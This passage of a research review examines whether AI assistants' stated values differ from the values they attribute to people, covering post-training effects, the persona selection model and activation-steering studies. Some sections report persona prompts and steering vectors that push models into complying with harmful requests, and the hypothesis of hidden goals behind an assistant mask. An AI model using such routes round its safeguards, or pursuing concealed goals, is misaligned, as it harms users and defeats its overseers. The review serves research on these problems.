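| Equal probability for every answer | 42% worse |
| Repeated answers from generative models | 41–104% worse |

The last row covers 31 models and at most 30 people. The main problem is how much the answers vary. Over 20 runs for the same person, a model gave nearly the same answers, while real people with similar profiles differ widely. In the full sample, the median generative model chose the ends of the scale in 3% of answers, compared with 27% for people. The decision models' probabilities were spread widely enough, but their averages were mostly wrong. Using a model's average forecast for every employee was almost as inaccurate as using its individual forecasts.

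In eight of ten product lines of generative models, the latest release scored lower than the earlier one on an overall measure of similarity to the human sample, and in five of these eight the drop was larger than the noise. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest post-training that favours moderate answers might be the cause, but they did not test this.

The profiles were little help in predicting anyone's answers, since even a regression trained on real people improved the forecasts by only 1%. The test is therefore harsh for a model that only needs to estimate an average. The sample was also small and not representative of Lithuanian workers, and work attitudes may be harder to predict than values.

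*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested how well four models predict people's values, using 16 World Values Survey questions in 63 countries. The models predicted individual answers from people's demographic details, and all four were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the best simple method based on other people's answers. They reproduced the overall distributions of answers reasonably well but exaggerated the differences between groups. In data from the United States, for example, political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in people's confidence in banks but up to 67% of the variation in a model's answers. A model could therefore estimate the average American's answers fairly well and still exaggerate how much the typical conservative's answers differ from them.

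The wording of the questions can also help a model predict answers. Someone who calls a vehicle comfortable will probably also call it pleasant, and guessing this requires no knowledge of people. *LLMs as survey respondents* (Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl, 2026) compared three models with two baselines that use only similarity of meaning. Given some of a person's answers, the baselines turn each possible new answer into a sentence and pick the one closest in meaning to something the person has already said.

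In a survey on automated driving, all three models beat the baselines whether they were given 20%, 50% or 80% of a person's answers. In a survey on light electric vehicles, the models had no clear advantage when given 20%, and one baseline was slightly better at preserving the relationships between answers. Only the automated-driving data are public, so remembering them from training may have helped the models on that survey. The difference in subject could also explain the results, and two surveys are too few to separate these explanations.

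*Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) reports that simulated populations reproduce the human correlations between Schwartz values, and do so better when researchers base the mix of simulated people on human data. But items on neighbouring values in Schwartz's circle tend to have similar meanings, so the baselines might produce some of the same pattern.

### Which estimates can be trusted?

Models' estimates are most reliable for the average answer of a large, well-documented population. They are less reliable for poorer countries and for the typical member of a political group, and repeated answers from ordinary chat models poorly reflect how much people vary. Sequences of behaviour are even harder to estimate. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) found that eight of 11 models matched people's first-round contributions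 in a game about sharing money, but none matched their contributions at the end.

The order of a model's estimates is often more accurate than their size. Gemma matched people on which ending suggested the most malice but underestimated how much it suggested. The old GPT-4 model in Rozen and colleagues' study ranked power correctly for imagined people but had them reject it twice as strongly as real people do. A ranking of what people care about may therefore be usable even when the estimated distances between values are not. Errors in Wu and Shi's study exceed one point on a six-point scale, which is large enough that they could hide a perceived gap or create one.

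Both examples make people look kinder or less interested in power than they are. If such errors are common, an assistant that gives high weight to benevolence and low weight to power will seem closer to people than it is. The evidence is too narrow to justify a standard correction. Researchers can instead measure E on items that people in the relevant population have already answered, preferably in an unpublished survey, and check the direction of the errors for each value. If those items cover the values in question, H from the same survey is a better guide to people's values than any adjusted E, but E is still needed to describe the values the model attributes to people.

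## Does post-training produce the gap?

A base model has no assistant profile, since it answers as whichever speaker the text suggests. In one sense, then, post-training creates the perceived gap because it creates the assistant (or, under the persona selection model, selects it from characters the model could already play). Post-training could also widen the gap by moving the assistant's values, A, away from those of ordinary people. It could also make the model's estimate of people's values, E, less accurate, in which case part of the measured gap would come from the model's errors about humans.

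### Does instruction tuning move the assistant's values?

The obvious test is to ask a base model and its instruction-tuned version, which has been further trained to follow requests, the same value questions. Chetvergov and colleagues did this for 13 pairs of models while comparing elicitation methods, but got almost no usable ratings from the base models. Only one of the 13 base models followed the rating format more than 1% of the time, and it did so about a third of the time. No pair had enough data to compare ratings.

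Free-text answers were easier to compare because a base model can write them without following a format. The median difference between tuned and base models was close to zero for all ten Schwartz values, ranging from −0.025 for achievement to +0.004 for hedonism and tradition. By comparison, the average benevolence score was 0.15. The tuned model scored higher than its base model on benevolence in only four of the 13 pairs, and on universalism in five. Chetvergov and colleagues do not claim that instruction tuning changes values.

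These results don't show that post-training leaves values unchanged, either. A median near zero can hide large changes in opposite directions. In the Gemma 2 9B base model's free text, the two highest values were achievement (0.153) and self-direction (0.080). In the tuned version, they were self-direction (0.111) and security (0.097), so achievement fell by at least 0.056. The scoring model also found no values in almost half of the answers, which would make a real shift harder to detect.

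Even if base models could fill in a questionnaire, a change in their scores might not carry over to what they write. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, gave eight open-weight models two standard questionnaires on the Schwartz values. They also measured the probability each model assigned to ready-made replies to everyday queries. Earlier research on people had linked these replies to particular values. The value rankings from the two questionnaires were similar, with an average correlation of 0.74, but the reply probabilities correlated with them at only about 0.3. In all eight models, power ranked higher and hedonism ranked lower by reply probability than on the longer questionnaire.

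One reason is that models can recognise which value a standard questionnaire item measures, as Song and colleagues found. The models' answers also became less consistent when the researchers rewrote the items to hide the value. Instruction tuning could therefore change how a model describes itself more than it changes what the model tends to write. A questionnaire comparison would also need centred scores. A base model that picks each point on a six-point scale equally often will average 3.5 on every value, so if tuning taught it to agree with most statements, all its raw scores would rise without any change in its priorities.

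The direction of change can also differ between developers. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared base and tuned models on conflicts between a cultural norm and a personal preference. After tuning, Llama's answers shifted towards personal preference and Qwen's shifted slightly the same way, while DeepSeek's and Mistral's shifted towards the norm. Tuning might therefore raise conformity, in Schwartz's sense, in one model family and lower it in another, which would also produce a median near zero.

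### Which part of post-training matters?

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. Preference optimisation then trains the model to favour answers that people or another model preferred over alternatives. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four Llama and Qwen models through both stages. At intervals during training, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed.

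Most of the change came early in supervised fine-tuning, and its direction depended on the examples. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points. That probability neared its peak after 9% of the training steps. Training the same base model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic tasks, raised the probability of a neutral answer by 1 point and the probability of an answer supporting immigration by 15 points.

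Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat had this effect because its answers came from GPT-3.5, which often declined to take sides. If so, the trained models learned a stance from another company's product without anyone having to choose it. This matters for questionnaires because a model that has learned to avoid taking sides may choose middling ratings on contested items and so look moderate, regardless of what it would say if pressed.

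Bhatia and colleagues conclude that standard preference optimisation does little to change these stances, because the preferred and rejected answers in common datasets usually express the same ones. But in their own results, SimPO raised support on climate change by 27 percentage points, while DPO raised it by one point with the same data. The SimPO increase was larger than the one Alpaca had produced in support on immigration. When they built a dataset whose preferred and rejected answers took clearly different stances, preference optimisation changed the model's stances, and the result depended on the method.

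A small imbalance in the examples can also become a larger one in the model. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, selected survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They then trained three base models on 11 mixtures of the two groups' answers, from 0% to 100% of one group's. An agreement score gives the resulting preference:

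Agr = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model gives the first and the second group's majority answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of the training examples follow the Democratic majority and the trained model's score is 0.85. It has amplified the imbalance by 0.15.

On questions that the training data covered in different wording, all three models amplified the imbalance under all five sequences of training methods. On questions that the data did not cover, the models moved towards the more common group, but less. When the models reasoned before answering, the score came close to the actual mixture. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture restored neutrality from any starting point, whereas DPO on a balanced mixture barely changed the models' preferences.

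The experiment shows that an assistant's profile can be more lopsided than the data it was trained on, even if the developer had no preference between the groups. Because it compares mixtures with each other, it doesn't show how much ordinary post-training changes a base model.

### How much of the gap do developers intend?

Some of the difference between assistants and people is deliberate. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude not to tell even white lies, such as claiming to love an unwanted gift, and acknowledges that many people consider these acceptable. In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its assistant to take an objective point of view by default and to describe the main positions on contested questions fairly, which most people don't feel obliged to do when they answer a survey on abortion or immigration.

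An assistant that meets these aims will differ from the average person on honesty and on how readily it takes sides. The actual gap then has an intended part and an unintended one. If D is the profile a developer was aiming for,

A − H = (A − D) + (D − H)

The first term is how far training missed the developer's target, and the second is the difference the developer wanted. Suppose the centred scores for benevolence are 1.0 for the assistant, 0.9 for the target and 0.4 for people. The developer then intended 0.5 of the 0.6 gap, and training missed the target by 0.1. An assistant that matched people exactly would have missed the target by 0.5.

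Developers describe the conduct they want in prose, which a researcher would have to convert into scores before calculating D. The documents still help in deciding which gaps need explaining. Anthropic asked for a high standard of honesty, and if honesty training makes models lenient about disloyalty, as Kirgis suggests, that leniency is a side effect of an intended priority. Neither passage gives a reason for an assistant to value stimulation or achievement more than people do, so a gap there, if real, is more likely an accident of the data.

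### Do post-trained models predict people less well?

An assistant designed to differ from people could still have an accurate picture of them. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested whether post-training makes that picture less accurate. They assembled Psych-201, a collection of written transcripts from psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. Each transcript covers one participant's whole session, including the instructions, everything they saw and every response.

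In one experiment, participants press E if a word exists in English and R if it doesn't. One participant wrongly pressed R for "seaplane". A good model of people has to assign some probability to mistakes like this, but a good assistant should never make them.

Binz and colleagues gave each model the transcript up to a response and recorded the probability it assigned to what the person actually did. They summarised these probabilities as the average negative log-likelihood,

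NLL = −(1/N) Σ log P(r_n | transcript before r_n)

where r_n is the nth response and N is the number of responses. Lower is better. The best model, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 1.557, which corresponds to a probability of about 21% for a typical response.

They tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families and expressed each difference between a base model and its post-trained version as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The post-trained models were worse on average, whatever the training was for:

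| Comparison with the base model | Average d |
|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 0.11 |
| Training to reason step by step | 0.14 |
| Training to process images | 0.07 |
| Instruction tuning, Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Instruction tuning, Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Instruction tuning, Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Instruction tuning, Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

These effects are small by a common convention, which counts even a d of 0.2 as small. If the scores follow bell curves with equal spread, a d of 0.11 means that a randomly chosen score from the tuned model is worse than one from the base model about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. But the effect is consistent, because the base model did better in almost every direct comparison. Some people and tasks are much harder to predict than others, which raises the standard deviation and can make a consistent loss look small when divided by it.

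Newer Qwen base models predict people better than older ones, so the gap can widen across generations even if the tuned models have not become worse. The observed growth shows only that tuned models have not kept pace with their base models, and the figures come from a single developer.

Overconfidence in post-trained models can explain at most part of the loss. A model that gives 95% to the most common answer will score badly whenever someone chooses another. But if post-training only sharpened the probabilities, the most likely answer would stay the same, and so would the share of responses that the model predicts correctly. Binz and colleagues found that this share fell too. The prompt format is not the cause, since the main results use plain transcripts, and adding the tuned models' usual chat format made their predictions worse.

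The loss was largest in language and reasoning tasks. Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct reasoning overwrites human shortcuts and biases. Adding facts about the participant, such as age, nationality and questionnaire scores, hardly changed how well any model predicted that person's responses (d between −0.02 and 0.02).

Further training does not have to make a model worse at predicting people. Centaur, which was trained on part of the same collection, predicted people better on tasks it had not seen, with an average d of 0.28 (standard error 0.10). Whether further training makes a model worse therefore seems to depend on what the training rewards.

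### Does asking for a prediction about humans help?

The transcripts in Psych-201 do not indicate whether the model is answering as an assistant or predicting someone else. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested this directly by comparing 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 human decisions in strategic games. In bargaining, players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that shrinks with each round. In persuasion, a seller who profits from every sale recommends products of uncertain quality to a buyer over 20 rounds. In negotiation, a buyer and a seller exchange price offers. The remaining decisions come from the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes, each played for ten rounds. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

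For each decision, Shapira and colleagues took the probability the model gave to accepting, buying or cooperating and correlated it with what people did. The model with the higher correlation won the comparison. They left out pairs in which either model put less than 80% of its probability on the permitted answers, or in which neither model's correlation reached 0.3.

| Game | Human decisions | Base model wins | Post-trained model wins |
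|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated two-player games | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |
| Total | 10,050 | 213 | 22 |

The base models also won about five to one when both models in a pair received the same format, whether plain text or chat. In bargaining and negotiation, Shapira and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the models to predict what a human would do. With that prompt, the base models won 105 of 108 comparisons, about the same as the 101 of 106 they won with the standard prompt.

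That result bears most directly on E. If post-trained models predicted badly only because they answered as the assistant, asking them to predict a human should have narrowed the gap. It did not, but the prompt might have failed to move the models out of the assistant's role.

Win counts make the effect look more uniform than it is. In bargaining, the base models' median advantage in correlation was 0.22 for the smallest models and 0.36 for the largest, but in the repeated two-player games it was only 0.04 to 0.11. Because 97 of the 235 comparisons involve Qwen models, the comparisons are not independent, and the p-value that Shapira and colleagues report (below 10⁻⁴⁰) overstates the certainty. Still, the base models won most comparisons in each of the seven largest families. All the pairs are open-weight models, and the human players faced language models as opponents, usually without knowing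 it.

### When do post-trained models do better?

Post-trained models did better when there was no history of play to consider. Shapira and colleagues tested the pairs on 2,416 two-player games that people had played only once, and on 1,001 choices between two lotteries. They also split the longer games by round.

| Task | Base model wins | Post-trained model wins |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
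| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |
| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Negotiation, first round | 33 | 39 |
| Negotiation, later rounds | 56 | 1 |
| Persuasion, first round | 23 | 30 |
| Persuasion, later rounds | 31 | 8 |

The ratios are 4.1 to 1 for one-shot games and 2.2 to 1 for lotteries. General damage from post-training would have made the tuned models worse everywhere, so Shapira and colleagues look for a more selective effect. They distinguish a normative model, which predicts the behaviour people approve of, from a descriptive one, which predicts what people do. People who rate a chatbot's answers tend to prefer cooperation and fairness, but real players also bluff and take revenge over many rounds, which raters would be less likely to reward.

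The mathematics of a common training method shows how approval could change a model's predictions. When training rewards a model but penalises it for moving too far from where it started, the best possible result is

π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β)

where π₀(x) is the starting probability of an output x, r(x) is its reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a base model gives 60% to forgiving an opponent and 40% to retaliating. If forgiving earns a reward of 1, retaliating earns 0 and β is 1, the probability of forgiving rises to 80%. If people really do retaliate 40% of the time, the trained model is now wrong about them. This example assumes that a reward for the assistant's own conduct carries over to its predictions about others. The formula does not say that it will, but the game results suggest that some of it does.

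This explanation uses "normative" in two senses. In the one-shot games, the standard is the Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. The post-trained models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with that standard, compared with 0.28 for the base models' predictions and 0.62 for people's choices. But in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other, which a rater looking for cooperation would be unlikely to reward. Post-trained models won on that type of game too, by 57 to 14. They may be better at recalling the textbook answer or working out the payoffs, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that such games are common in training data.

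Psych-201 also includes risky choices, but the post-trained models did worse in every one of its domains. The studies use different measures, and a likelihood penalises overconfidence more heavily than a correlation with the share of people choosing each lottery. A Psych-201 transcript also contains everything the participant did earlier in the session, so it resembles a later round more than a first one.

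### Does this apply to values?

Both studies measure choices in experiments, so extending their results to values is an inference. Accepting a low offer or misjudging a word reveals little about how much someone cares about tradition. Neither study shows whether post-training makes a model overestimate or underestimate people's benevolence. Of the more than 100 studies that Psych-201 adds to its predecessor, only two concern moral judgement.

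Evidence from opinion surveys is closer to the question about values. Shapira and colleagues cite work by Suh and colleagues that found post-trained models much worse than base models at predicting opinions without examples. In *SimBench* (2025), base models were more accurate on questions where human answers were diverse than on those where most people agreed, and instruction-tuned models showed the reverse. This could mostly reflect how evenly the models spread probability across the options. A model that gives every option a similar probability will look accurate when people are divided, even if it has no information about the question, and a confident model will look accurate when they agree. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) adds that the studies in which models give similar answers under different assigned identities used mainly or only post-trained models, so they cannot show that post-training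 is the cause.

If post-training pushes a model's picture of people towards approved conduct, the perceived gap between the assistant's values and people's will shrink even though the assistant's values are no closer to anyone's. This would hide part of the gap that post-training creates. Wu and Shi's finding that models attribute too little malice to a whistleblower fits this pattern, but they did not compare those models with their base versions. A direct test would ask both versions how a typical person answers a value questionnaire. Taking the probability of each rating from the model, as Shapira and colleagues did for decisions, would make a base model's trouble with formats matter less.

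## Does the gap belong to the assistant character or to the whole model?

Post-training adjusts parameters that the model uses for every character it plays, so it may affect other characters besides the assistant. Some of the assistant's values (A) could then carry over into the model's estimate of typical humans' values (E).

The gap between the values the model expresses as an assistant (A) and those it attributes to typical humans (E) has three possible explanations. The assistant may be one character among many, so that changing the character changes the values expressed while the model's knowledge of people stays the same. The gap may also come from a response style, a habit of giving answers that look good. Or every character the model plays, including the typical human, may share some preferences, in which case A − E leaves out those shared preferences and measures only the remaining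 differences.

| Explanation | Prediction for A | Prediction for E | Further prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate characters | Shows the assistant's traits | Does not depend on A | Other characters have profiles of their own |
| Response style | Too flattering | Accurate if the habit affects only answers about oneself, too flattering if it affects all answers | A changes when items hide which answer looks good |
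| Shared preferences | Shows preferences found in every character | Moves from the survey data towards A | Models with different assistants give different estimates of people |

These predictions can overlap. Suppose people's centred score for benevolence is 0.4 and the assistant's is 1.0. With separate characters and accurate knowledge, E is also 0.4. If a quarter of the difference carries over into answers about the typical human, E is 0.55. But a flattering habit that adds 0.6 to answers about oneself and 0.15 to answers about others would also give 1.0 and 0.55, so we can't distinguish these two explanations from one pair of profiles.

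Response style may explain part of the gap, since Plisiecki and colleagues linked differences between assistants to social desirability, and Wu and Shi found that a model's self-reports showed more concern for others than its activations did. Most of the evidence on the other two explanations comes from research on characters and preferences in general.

### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) states the first explanation most fully. In this account, users mostly interact with the Assistant, the character that post-training refined. The model is more like the author of a story, and we can describe what a character values without claiming that the author values anything.

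On this view, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give a certain answer to a certain request, and they predict that training on the answer makes the Assistant more like that character. In its strictest form, the idea is that training works like Bayesian updating:

P(c | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, c) P(c)

where c is a possible character, x is the request and y is the answer the model trains on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Assistant is a careful programmer with probability 95% and a malicious one with probability 5%. Asked for ordinary code, the careful one inserts a security flaw 2% of the time and the malicious one 60% of the time. After one example of flawed code, the probability of malice rises from 5% to 61%.

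This would explain a surprising result that Marks and colleagues cite, in which models trained to write insecure code also began saying they wanted to harm people. The effect disappeared when researchers used the same code but added a user request for it to be insecure. A careful programmer would also write insecure code if asked, so the code was no longer evidence of malice. Marks and colleagues think the strictest form of the idea is somewhat too strong, because post-trained models contain a small share of internal features that their base models lack.

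If the persona selection model is right, post-training need not change the model's picture of people, but that picture could influence the assistant. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Marks and colleagues attribute such language to the human characters from which the model builds the Assistant. If the Assistant's values also come from these characters, they should resemble the values the model attributes to people where post-training did not guide them, and the gap should be largest for the values that developers trained. Nobody appears to have tested this with a questionnaire.

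The persona selection model also makes it harder to separate a character from a response style, since flattering answers may come from a character who wants to look good. Marks and colleagues warn that a model trained to deny having emotions might infer that the Assistant has them and is hiding them. A low hedonism rating could then come from a character that values pleasure but hides it.

### Is there anything behind the character?

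Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour its character explains. The question is whether all of the goal-directed behaviour comes from the Assistant or some of it comes from elsewhere in the model. They describe several possibilities:

- On the "operating system" view, the model is a neutral simulator and has no goals of its own.
- On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the model has alien goals and plays the Assistant as a mask.
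- On the "router" view, post-training creates a simple mechanism that chooses which character to play, and the choice itself can serve a goal that none of the characters has.
- Another human-like character might be acting the part of the Assistant, or the model might be following a story in which the Assistant later turns bad.

The router view would make A harder to interpret. If a model switches to a modest character when answering a questionnaire and to a bolder one when working on a task, the questionnaire measures only the modest one, even though neither character is misreporting its values.

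How models continue text outside the chat format gives some evidence against a strong version of the shoggoth view. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual markers of a conversation, it continued them as part of a computer file. A base model might do the same, and continuing the text this way doesn't obviously serve any hidden goal.

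But they also found a case where the assistant's preferences affected text that was not the assistant's. A user's message offers the assistant one of two tasks depending on a coin flip, and the model has to continue that message with the result of the flip. In one example, heads meant a probability problem about dice and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

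Marks and colleagues paired each of five tasks that Claude prefers with each of five that it avoids, and tested each pair with the preferred task once as heads and once as tails, making 50 versions. The post-trained model gave much more probability to the preferred outcome, whereas its base model typically gave about 50% to each. A general habit of writing "heads" cannot explain the result, because the preferred task was heads in only half of the versions.

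The user in this prompt is a human character, and how a coin lands does not depend on an assistant's preferences, so an accurate prediction of the user's text should be close to even. Marks and colleagues suggest that an operating-system view could explain the result as "persona leakage", in which the Assistant's traits become more likely in everything the model writes. That would support the third explanation, and a similar leak could change the ratings a model gives when answering as a typical human.

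This result is still only weak evidence about values. The test used the tasks Claude most and least prefers, and developers train hard against helping with mass poisoning. They have much less reason to train a preference for tradition over stimulation. The model may also have learned to expect conversations that go well for the assistant, which would bias the coin without changing how the model represents people. Marks and colleagues do not think their observations give much evidence for any one view.

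### What does the Assistant Axis measure?

Lu and colleagues derived the Assistant Axis from their comparison of the default assistant with 275 roles, which used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The models answered 240 questions, such as how the speaker views people who take credit for others' work, under five instructions for each role. After removing answers that did not fit the role, Lu and colleagues took the difference between the average activations:

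v = mean activation as the assistant − mean activation across the roles

An activation with a large component along v is typical of the assistant. Lu and colleagues also found the direction along which the roles differ most. In all three models, this direction was close to v and ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as bards, to roles like analyst and reviewer.

The researchers then steered the models by adding a multiple of v to the activations during a response. When prompted to act as a debugger, Qwen normally still gave its name as Qwen. When also steered away from the assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience. Stronger steering in this direction often produced mystical or theatrical prose. Without steering, prompts that gave the models a character willing to help with something harmful got them to comply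 65 to 89% of the time. Steering towards the assistant made them much less likely to comply.

The axis has some meaning before post-training. Lu and colleagues took the axis from two post-trained models, added it to the corresponding base models, and had those models continue phrases such as "My job is to". The continuations described more supportive professions, such as therapist and consultant, and fewer religious purposes. They conclude that the assistant mainly inherits from helpful human characters already present in the base model. This fits the persona selection model and is another reason A and E might overlap.

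A model can also leave the assistant's region without anyone asking it to. Lu and colleagues call this persona drift when the model slips into behaviour unlike its usual character. In conversations of up to 15 turns, with other models playing the users, the three models stayed close to the assistant when the subject was coding or writing, but moved away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The latest user message predicted much of the model's position on the axis (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but poorly predicted how far the model had moved since its previous answer.

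Responses further from the assistant on the axis were more often followed by harmful ones (r = 0.39 to 0.52). Keeping activations from falling below a typical assistant level reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. But the axis measures how closely a response resembles the assistant's, not how good its values are. In Qwen, the demon role gave more harmful answers than the angel role, though both were about equally far from the assistant.

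Neither Lu and colleagues nor Marks and colleagues measured a value profile. Lu and colleagues used the answers they collected to locate characters in the activations, and they leave profiles of preferences and values to future work. Their results therefore don't show that moving along the axis changes a model's scores for benevolence or power.

To test whether the gap belongs to the assistant character or to the whole model, a researcher could steer a model towards the assistant while it answers as a typical human, and see whether its answers move towards those it gives as the assistant. The researcher could also check how stable the assistant's own answers are, because a model that fills in a questionnaire after a long emotional conversation may have drifted from its default character. The evidence comes from three mid-sized open-weight models and simulated users, so larger commercial models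 may drift more or less.

### Do different characters share preferences?

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, studied how a model represents what each character prefers. They repeatedly offered Gemma 3 27B two tasks, let it choose which to do, and used the choices to calculate a utility (a preference score) for each of 6,000 tasks. They then trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the model's activations:

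u_c(T) = w · x_c(T) + b

Here x_c(T) is the activation when the model reads task T while playing character c, and w and b are parameters learned in training. Gilg and colleagues trained the probe only on the default Assistant, then applied it to six other characters: a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an AI called Aura that claims subjective experience, and a cruel man named Damien Kross.

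To test whether w affects choices, they added it to the activations for one task and subtracted it for the other. Across the range of steering strengths they report, the probability that the model chose the first task rose from about 0.05 to about 0.95, averaged over the six characters. Steering only one of the two tasks had about half the effect.

So a direction learned from the Assistant controls the choices of a character who enjoys cruelty. This doesn't show that the two share values, because in the formula w is the same for every character while x_c(T) depends on who is choosing. A harmful task could move the activations against w when the Assistant reads it and along w when Kross reads it. The two characters would then rank the task in opposite ways on the same scale.

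Gilg and colleagues found this pattern in a test of 500 harmful tasks, each paired with a harmless version on the same topic. After a response that carried out the task, the probe scored the harmless version 4.52 higher on average with the Assistant and 1.15 lower with Kross. Across all tasks, Kross's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the Assistant's. The Assistant's probe still predicted Kross's utilities with a correlation of 0.24. That is better than copying the Assistant's preferences, but it explains only about 6% of the variation.

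Gilg and colleagues consider whether w instead represents compliance with the prompt that describes the character. They argue against this partly because steering made Kross choose harmless tasks, contrary to his description. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because if w marks a task as the one the prompt calls for, adding w to a harmless task could make that task seem to be what Kross should do. Their better evidence comes from 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B with characters trained into the parameters. No prompt described a character to these models, and the Assistant's probe still predicted preferences better than copying did. They accept that they have not ruled out every explanation based on following instructions.

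They also looked for a trace of the Assistant in all the characters. When they trained a probe on one character and applied it to another, its errors leaned mainly towards the character it was trained on. The errors also leaned somewhat towards the Assistant, but slightly more towards the mathematician. If every character had the Assistant's preferences underneath, the errors should have leaned more towards the Assistant than towards the mathematician. This counts against a strong version of the third explanation, at least for these characters.

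But none of these characters is a typical human. Gilg and colleagues selected characters whose preferences differed from the Assistant's and from each other's, and the prompts described many of those preferences. For instance, one prompt described the mathematician as someone who would rather solve a hard problem than write prose. Weak correlations between such characters show that a model can follow a description of unusual tastes. They are less informative about a typical human, whose preferences the model has to supply itself.

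The characters a model plays may differ less when the prompt leaves more to the model. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) found that in design tasks, simulated people with no described features had very similar preferences to detailed characters based on real participants. The simulated people also never openly disliked every option or mentioned personal aversions. This could be because the assistant's politeness carries over into every character, or because the model lacks human experience to draw on.

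The results may not extend to other models either. Gilg and colleagues could not steer choices in the larger Qwen 3.5 122B with the methods they tried. When they trained a sadistic character into that model's parameters, the Assistant's probe scored −0.10 at predicting the sadist's preferences, and the sadist's probe scored 0.05 at predicting the Assistant's, both close to zero. Characters' preferences might be more separate in larger models, or training might create preferences differently from prompting.

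Knowledge can also cross between characters. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026) points out that one model plays every simulated respondent, so facts a person could not know may still affect that person's answers. It tests for this by comparing a character's rating of a real item with the same character's rating of an invented one that the model does not recognise. Values have no obvious equivalent of the invented item, because a model always has some idea of what people think about kindness or power. Asking the character whether its answers were affected would not help, since the same model would write the reply.

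### Which parts of value expression are shared?

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* comes closer to the Schwartz values. Using about 26,000 real queries to chatbots, it compared models' intrinsic answers, given with no system prompt, with their prompted answers for each of the ten values. For each value and each condition, it calculated a value vector:

v = mean activation when the answer expresses the value − mean activation when it does not

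The two vectors for a value overlapped. To see what each contributed, the study added them to the activations of Qwen2.5 7B as it completed the Portrait Values Questionnaire in English. It then removed from each vector the part that pointed along the other and repeated the test.

| Vector | Average increase in rating on the six-point scale |
|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 1.86 |
| Prompted | 2.44 |
| Intrinsic, overlap removed | 0.23 |
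| Prompted, overlap removed | 1.31 |

The part that the intrinsic and prompted vectors share contains much of the meaning of the values. When the study mapped this shared part for all ten values, the values formed groups that roughly matched Schwartz's circle. The differences between the two kinds of vector showed no such pattern. A model therefore seems to use much of the same representation of benevolence whether or not a prompt asks for it. As with Gilg and colleagues' probe, this doesn't mean that the model gives benevolence the same weight in both conditions.

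The part unique to the intrinsic vector made answers more varied. For achievement, it produced words such as "work" and "project", while the prompted vector more often produced "achievement" and "goals". The part unique to the prompted vector made models comply more with instructions, even in tasks unrelated to values. Adding the average difference between the prompted and intrinsic vectors to Llama 3.1 8B raised the success rate of harmful requests on one test from 13.3% to 97.2%.

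This matters for A − E because a typical-human prompt contains an instruction and a neutral prompt usually doesn't. The effort to comply could account for some of the difference between the two profiles, for example by making the imagined person more stereotyped. The study did not test a typical-human prompt, so we don't know how large this effect is. Giving the assistant an equally explicit instruction to answer as itself would help control for it.

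The word "intrinsic" could also mislead readers, because a chat model with no system prompt normally plays the default assistant. The intrinsic vectors may therefore describe how that character expresses values, and they cannot show that the model has values of its own apart from the characters it plays.

### What can a gap between A and E establish?

A reliable gap shows that a model's stated values depend on who the prompt says is answering. Once a researcher has ruled out noise and differences in wording, the described respondent is the likely cause of the gap. Researchers who report results from a neutral prompt as the values of "the model" should therefore also say which character gave the answers.

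The gap does not show how separate the characters are. In the earlier example, a gap of 0.45 remained even though a quarter of the difference between people and the assistant had leaked into E. The gap also does not show that the assistant holds the values it reports, because a flattering self-description produces a gap too.

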